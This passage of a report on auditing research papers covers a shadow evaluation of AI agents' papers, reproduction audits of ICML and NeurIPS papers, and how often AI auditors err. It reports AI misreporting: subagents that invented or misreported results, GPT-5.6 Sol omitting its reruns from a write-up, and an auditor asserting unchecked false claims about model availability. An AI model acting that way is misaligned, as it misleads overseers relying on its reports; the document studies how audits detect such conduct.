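The auditor still has to recognise which runs belong together. Ten training runs with different names and trivially different settings can look like ten separate experiments, so the auditor has to compare the configuration files as well as the scores. The agent's reasoning can settle whether the runs are related, as Fable 5's remark about fishing did. If the history is incomplete, the auditor can use computing time as a rougher check. An agent that used 3,000 GPU-hours but reports experiments that need only 400 has left 2,600 unexplained, though much of that time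 may have gone to ordinary debugging.

Selection by test score can occur without intent. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, reversing only the test scores changed which candidate the systems picked.

### Two honest papers that the experts rejected

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran real experiments and reported failures openly, but the researchers who knew the questions best rejected both of the agents' papers.

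Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the human paper, and an author of that paper then reviewed the agent's result as if for the conference. The group calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and each reviewer had spent months on the question.

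Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. They had six days, $3,000 for model fees, GPU time for experiments and full web access. The group stepped in three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and to ask for clearer writing.

One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. Training a model to be more cheerful, for example, changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agent had to find out whether such changes could serve as directions in a "trait space" for measuring and controlling personas. The other question was about prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data and can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that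 would detect this loss of accuracy without knowing the correct answers for the new data.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments, and supplied a script to reproduce all the results. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and the code, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, although seven of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected cherry-picking or similar practices. Subagents, to which an agent can delegate tasks, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

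The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. In the persona project, the agent gave a competing method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. In the TabPFN project, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

David Africa reviewed the persona paper and gave it 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1, a strong reject, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. Nguyen still praised the paper's honesty and its thorough account of its limitations.

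GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in the two studies. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with Sol, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In InnovationEval, Sol left its reruns out of the write-up. One possible reason is that InnovationEval set a score to beat, so the agent could benefit from lucky runs, but there are far too few runs to test this.

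### Which objections an audit could have found

Few of the reviewers' objections were about things a rerun would test. The table sorts the main objections by how fully the project's files could have settled them.

| Paper | Objection | What the files could settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | The text and an appendix describe different rules for raising the alarm | Which rule the code uses | Whether the rule is new |
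| TabPFN | The agent wrote its own version of a rival method, D3M, although the original code is public | Whether the two versions perform equally well | Very little |
| TabPFN | The proposed alarm repeats earlier work | What the alarm calculates | Whether someone has already published it |
| TabPFN | A few signals failed, so the paper concludes that none can work | Which signals the agent tried | Whether they cover the plausible options |
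| Personas | The five traits look hand-picked | When the agent chose them, and any reasons it recorded | What a principled choice would have been |
| Personas | The measure of a trait may be circular | How the script calculates it | Whether it measures the trait |
| Personas | A necessary control experiment is missing | That the agent never ran it | Why the claim needs it |
| Personas | The method has no clear use | Whether it beats its rival in the tests | Whether it would be useful for anything else |

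An audit could have largely settled the two objections at the top. Nguyen noticed from the text alone that the alarm rules conflicted and asked which one the agent had used, a question static analysis could answer. An auditor could also have run the public D3M code alongside the agent's version.

The code would help someone spot the circular measure only if they already suspected a problem. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by the share of words from a list for that trait. A model could score well by learning little more than the vocabulary. Rerunning the script would give the same score, and the paper described the measure accurately. The agent also used language models as judges, but only for some of the runs.

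The missing control is a similar problem. The agent showed that its trait directions had more structure than random ones, but any training might produce some structure, so Africa wanted a comparison with the weight changes from training on general instructions. An auditor can confirm that the agent never ran this comparison, but endless other runs are also missing, and someone has to know that this one matters.

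The logs also help explain weaknesses that the reviewers could see only in the finished papers. The persona agent had budgeted 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, based on small experiments. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents gave up on their best ideas too early. To judge this, they needed both the timestamps and a sense of how much evidence an agent should have before abandoning an idea.

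Some of these judgments did not require a human. A subagent that saw only the PDF and a review form raised many of the same objections, including the circular measure and the general claim based on a few failed signals. It never recommended acceptance, but it usually rated the papers as weak rejects and listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. This AI reviewer's accuracy is hard to judge because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, by contrast, recommended accepting early drafts.

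### What an expert reader adds

An artifact audit starts from the claims in the paper, so it can miss that the paper answers a different question from the one assigned. The TabPFN task required an alarm that depended on something special about these networks and would not work as well on other models. After its attempts failed, the agent argued that the networks' internal workings offered no advantage and proposed an alarm that used only their output predictions, which would work on many other models too. Every number about this alarm could be correct, and the task would still be unsolved. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which may have pushed it towards a negative result.

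Nguyen's review also distinguishes a true conclusion from a justified one. Nguyen had worked on the problem and agreed that the signals the agent tested do not work, but objected to generalizing from those failures to all possible signals, calling this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". More reruns of the failed tests would have made the failures more certain but would not have justified the generalization.

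The persona paper had a related weakness. One of its tests was meant to show whether traits affect harmful behaviour, but the agent never managed to produce that behaviour. Africa thought this was largely due to the small, hand-written training texts, since such behaviour is hard to elicit. A test like this can give a negative result on every rerun and still provide little evidence about the traits' effect.

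Judging whether a comparison is fair also requires knowing the alternatives. The TabPFN paper reported that its alarm beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, the alarm's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1), and the paper did not compare it with the two methods on those changes. Nguyen also recognised the alarm as either one earlier method or part of another, and named the papers. If that is right, the agent had compared an existing method with its competitors and presented the result as a contribution.

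Expert reviewers have blind spots too. Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the question in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. Missing that point is a reason to reject the agent's paper only if the human paper's approach was the right one. Both reviewers are co-authors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have released the reviews so that others can disagree with them, and have also released the agents' files for the persona project.

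Reviewers wrote one review for each of two papers, which came from five runs, including two pilots and the repeat with Sol. Both papers were rejected, but that is statistically compatible with an underlying rejection rate as low as about 16%. The reviewers did not see a paper that a person had written in six days, so the scores do not show how an agent compares with a researcher under the same deadline.

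Expert reading would not have replaced the audit in InnovationEval, because Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated trainings. A specialist who had only that text could have doubted the method's novelty but could not have counted the runs. *Into the Unknown* has an AI judge do both kinds of check, first auditing each paper's integrity and then assessing the science against criteria that draw on scientists' views. Human review of the science is slow. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each one needed an expert on its exact question and days of reviewing.

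## The same audits on human papers, and how often auditors err

People also publish results that their code does not produce. In 2026 several groups used AI agents to audit human-written papers from leading machine learning conferences, though many authors presumably had some help from AI. The agents failed to reproduce much of what they tested. Their failure rate gives a rough baseline for AI-written papers, but an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the paper, and auditors also make mistakes.

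### Rerunning the top papers from ICML 2026

In July 2026 SAI, a US company that reviews research, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. These papers were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, SAI's software first reads a paper as a reviewer would. It then downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper.

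Only 104 of the papers had released code. The other 64 were not tested this way, though some may have had little to run. The first entry in papers.cool's *ICML.2026*, a list of the 168 orals, is a largely theoretical paper that proves theorems about neural networks.

SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. Press reports disagree about the total number of papers. 机器之心 gives it as 105 completed reproductions, whereas 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives it as 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above 80% is therefore either 7.6% or 8.7%.

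How SAI treated experiments that its agents never finished matters much more. For the median paper, the agents reproduced 28–30% of the claims. Excluding experiments that they had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on the available hardware raises the median to 42–50%. 程 describes 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, but these are simply all the papers other than the 34 that passed the 40% mark. With those experiments excluded, at least half of the papers would have passed it.

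Cost explains some of the gaps. SAI estimated that rerunning one of these papers in full would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 papers, including one at nearly $2.2 million.

### Why a failed rerun is weak evidence of fabrication

Many of the failures had mundane causes: missing files, incomplete instructions, or code that relied on software libraries that no longer worked together. Four papers used models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

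Other failures were real mismatches. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In the released model, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. An auditor can find this by counting parameters, without repeating any training, though the authors may have uploaded a different version than they tested. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge nor a script that could produce the table. FabScore, the claim-by-claim audit of AI-written papers, would class those scores as unverifiable.

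程 points out that failure to reproduce a result is very different from research fraud. A made-up example shows how little a failure may reveal. Suppose that 5% of papers have an invented main result, and that reruns fail for 90% of those papers and 65% of honest ones. The probability that a paper with a failed rerun has an invented result is then

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.65) ≈ 6.8%,

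up from 5% before the rerun. Failures are so common among honest papers that one more says almost nothing.

For similar reasons, SAI's figures cannot be compared directly with those for AI papers. FabScore verified 97.9% of the claims in the FARS papers, about three times the share that SAI's agents reproduced in the median ICML oral. But FabScore accepts a stored log as evidence, and FARS published its logs and raw results. When a human team releases only its code, its results can be checked only if someone else can run that code. The experiments also differ in size. FARS spent about $1,120 on an entire paper, roughly an eighth of the median cost of rerunning an ICML oral.

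### Checking human papers against their code

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 empirical papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Their method is closer to FabScore's. Their system, AuditOwl, has an AI agent compare each paper's claims with its code, and a separate pass then tries to refute the findings.

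AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of seven per paper. Most were gaps in the code or differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code. AuditOwl rated 388 of the discrepancies as high or medium severity. In only 8% of papers, it located the code behind every result it traced.

FabScore's label for that second kind of difference, "experiment fabrication", would therefore also apply to many papers by human researchers. It is harder to say whether AI systems produce more mismatches than people do, because AuditOwl counts discrepancies while FabScore counts claims. One faulty script behind a table of 50 numbers might count once in AuditOwl and 50 times in FabScore. A fair test would give both groups the same research questions and computing budget, and have one auditor check all the papers without knowing who wrote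 them.

Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of AuditOwl's findings. They judged two to be wrong and ten to be trivial. Given the sample size, the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 6%, which is consistent with FabScore's 1.4%. Neither figure covers problems the software missed.

Another study, from late 2025, estimated how often an AI checker raises false flags and how often it misses real mistakes. The checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong equations, in published papers from leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 83% of its flags were right, and it missed about 40% of real mistakes. These figures imply about 3.9 correct flags and 6.5 real mistakes per paper. Most of the mistakes were presumably minor, since the study found one that could affect how readers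 interpret the results in only 30.8% of NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of ICLR papers.

### When two audits disagree

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a much larger exercise with the research site alphaXiv. In 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML 2026 papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they produced 6,816 logbooks covering 35,908 claims. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

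Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, 11% of the total. Conflicts were possible only for papers that at least two teams had examined, so the rate among those papers must be at least as high.

Two teams can reach conflicting conclusions without either making a mistake. One may have run the full experiment and the other a smaller version, in which a real effect can disappear. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, sets the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference, and says that many papers come without code. For those papers, an agent has to write its own code from the description. This is closer to replication than to re-execution, and if it fails, the bug may be in the agent's code.

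An automated judge also assessed the Hugging Face results, which adds another possible source of error. A second AI judge passed twice as many of the Into the Unknown papers as the first did.

### Measuring an auditor against known answers

Conflicts show that auditors err, but measuring how often requires cases with known answers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* provides such cases for CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one company checks the work of another company's model. Ordinary software checks whatever fixed rules can verify, such as whether a cited number appears in its source file.

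The research began with short programs that had passed a set of visible tests. Hidden tests, which the auditor never saw, determined which programs were faulty. One reading by the auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, counting a program as caught if any of the eight found a serious fault.

Three preregistered studies then covered the parts of a scientific project. Tests written by scientists provided the right answers for scientific code, and rerunning the code provided them for reported results. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 false results that number-tracing software had missed, and it correctly identified the fault in 21 of those 23.

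For data, the researcher inserted faults into clean datasets. A program with rules taken from the datasets' documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, including 20 that only the AI auditor flagged, and both missed the other 28.

The table applies the same calculation as for the Carnegie Mellon auditor, assuming that one item in ten is faulty.

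| What the auditor checked | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| Short programs, 20 readings by three families of models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |
| Scientific code, 8 readings, with the specific step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |
| Data, with rules and the AI auditor combined | 80.0% | 2.9% | 75% |

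Extra readings catch more faults, but they also make each flag less reliable because every reading can raise a false alarm. The result for data is much better, though inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Allowing for uncertainty in the 2.9% alone, the chance that a flag is right could range from about 61% to 93%.

The definition of a flag can also reverse a comparison between auditors. When only objections serious enough to block the code counted, a stronger model from the same company as the one that wrote the short programs caught 3.6% of the faults in eight readings, while the standard auditor caught 30.0%. When the researcher also counted minor objections, the stronger model caught 59.1% and the standard auditor 34.5%. The stronger model had reported many of the faults but rated them too minor to block the code.

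Many of the missed faults may not have been real faults. Of the 57 faulty programs that the first three families of models never flagged, two AI raters judged that in 44 cases the written instructions did not settle which answer the hidden tests would accept. An auditor has the same difficulty when a methods section leaves out a detail and the programmer has to choose. Experts who examined the scientific benchmark also found contradictory instructions and tests strict enough to reject correct answers, so some of the "faulty" code may be correct.

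An AI agent ran this research and was one of the two raters who assessed the missed faults. Models from another company reviewed each of its reports over 3 to 21 rounds. The study is partly AI-generated research checked by AI auditors, so its figures deserve the same scrutiny as the papers discussed earlier.

Newer auditors can do far better on some tasks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the test with one error per paper. This is strong evidence that low detection rates from 2025 are out of date. However, they measured precision, the share of flags that are right, with an earlier model, so they report no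 false-alarm rate for Codex 5.6 Sol.

### Scientists rate the criticisms

These tests mostly use machine learning papers, and in most of them there is a definite answer to whether something is a fault. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

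GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

The comparison favours short reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the combined score is read as the share of good criticisms, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper, and a top-rated human review of average length would have contained about 4.2. An editor who wants few wasted comments might prefer GPT-5.2, but the human review would probably contain more valid criticisms.

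The AI reviewers could also open the papers' files, and 74% of the papers came with source code. Kim and colleagues note that human reviewers often skip the code for lack of time. One paper described a molecular simulation method that repeatedly solves a matrix equation. The AI reviewer found that the code passed its matrices to a standard solver with no protection against a known kind of failure, and reported that a small test of this step had crashed. In two comments on the same paper, a human reviewer instead suggested a comparison with another method and a possible application.

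The AI reviewer found the problem by reading and running code, and nobody could have described it so precisely from the manuscript alone. But the problem concerned how the method might fail in other uses. It did not show that any number in the paper was wrong, so an audit that counted it as a failed claim would be unfair to the authors.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the AI reviewers did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor issues. All three would be a problem in an artifact audit too, particularly losing track of material, since the papers with code had up to 8,285 code files.

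AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more often, in 21% of cases compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that overlap may come from correctly noticing the same obvious fault. Still, agreement between two AI auditors is weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who worked separately.

### Models that supposedly did not exist

An auditor's unfamiliarity with a subfield's conventions is hard to fix, but some auditing errors can be checked in a minute. In October 2025, Claude Code rated submission 284 to Agents4Science high-risk, partly on the grounds that OpenAI had no public models called "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" or "gpt-4.1" "as of January 2025".

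That date was nine months behind. OpenAI had released all four by October, and the conference had used GPT-5 as one of its three AI reviewers. Claude Code had probably relied on what it learned in training without checking whether anything had changed.

Claude Code repeated this error throughout the rest of the audit. It listed the supposedly missing models as a critical red flag, cited them as a reason to doubt that the code could reproduce the results, and called their appearance in the paper an inconsistency. It then suggested asking the authors whether the names were typos. An editor skimming the report might have mistaken this one error for four problems with the paper.

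Claude Code also had trouble with the subject of BadScientist, which tests AI reviewers with invented experiments. It listed the instructions to exaggerate results and the use of synthetic data as red flags, though it acknowledged that both were the purpose of the research.

The audit's other critical flag was valid because the submission contained no results. The paper might therefore have received the same rating without the audit's error about the models.

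The audit cited the line of the configuration file that contains "gpt-5", so a reader could check it. But the audit gave no source for its claim that the model did not exist. This mistake would have been much easier to catch if the auditor had been required to cite evidence for facts outside the project as well as inside it.

### An audit with no code

*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) recounts a dispute over an AI audit of research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley. An anonymous author published the audit in late October 2026. Two agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, tried to replicate the economists' analyses, and a third agent checked the results. The audit reported several problems. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on his blog, and Elon Musk spread Cowen's post.

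The author published a summary of the audit but no code or data, so readers could not tell whether the agents had used the right datasets, misread a variable or compared their output with the wrong table. The third agent's approval does little to rule out these errors, since it may have been prone to the same mistakes as the other two, and readers could not see what it had checked.

Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job. He said other researchers had scrutinised the work for years and that its code and data were public. Those researchers could all have missed an error, but public code lets others look for it. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomed the falling cost of checking published research but wanted replications to meet the same standard as the work they test. He thought the audit's missing code was reason enough to ignore it.

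Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, is less hopeful than Pielke. He thinks AI checks could help when authors and auditors cooperate, but expects adversarial audits to produce an endless stream of papers and counter-papers. The dispute so far supports him, since he could see nothing that anyone had gained from it. Pielke's standard would at least give the two sides something specific to argue about. If the author had released the agents' scripts and output, Saez and Zucman could have checked each alleged error and shown which were real.
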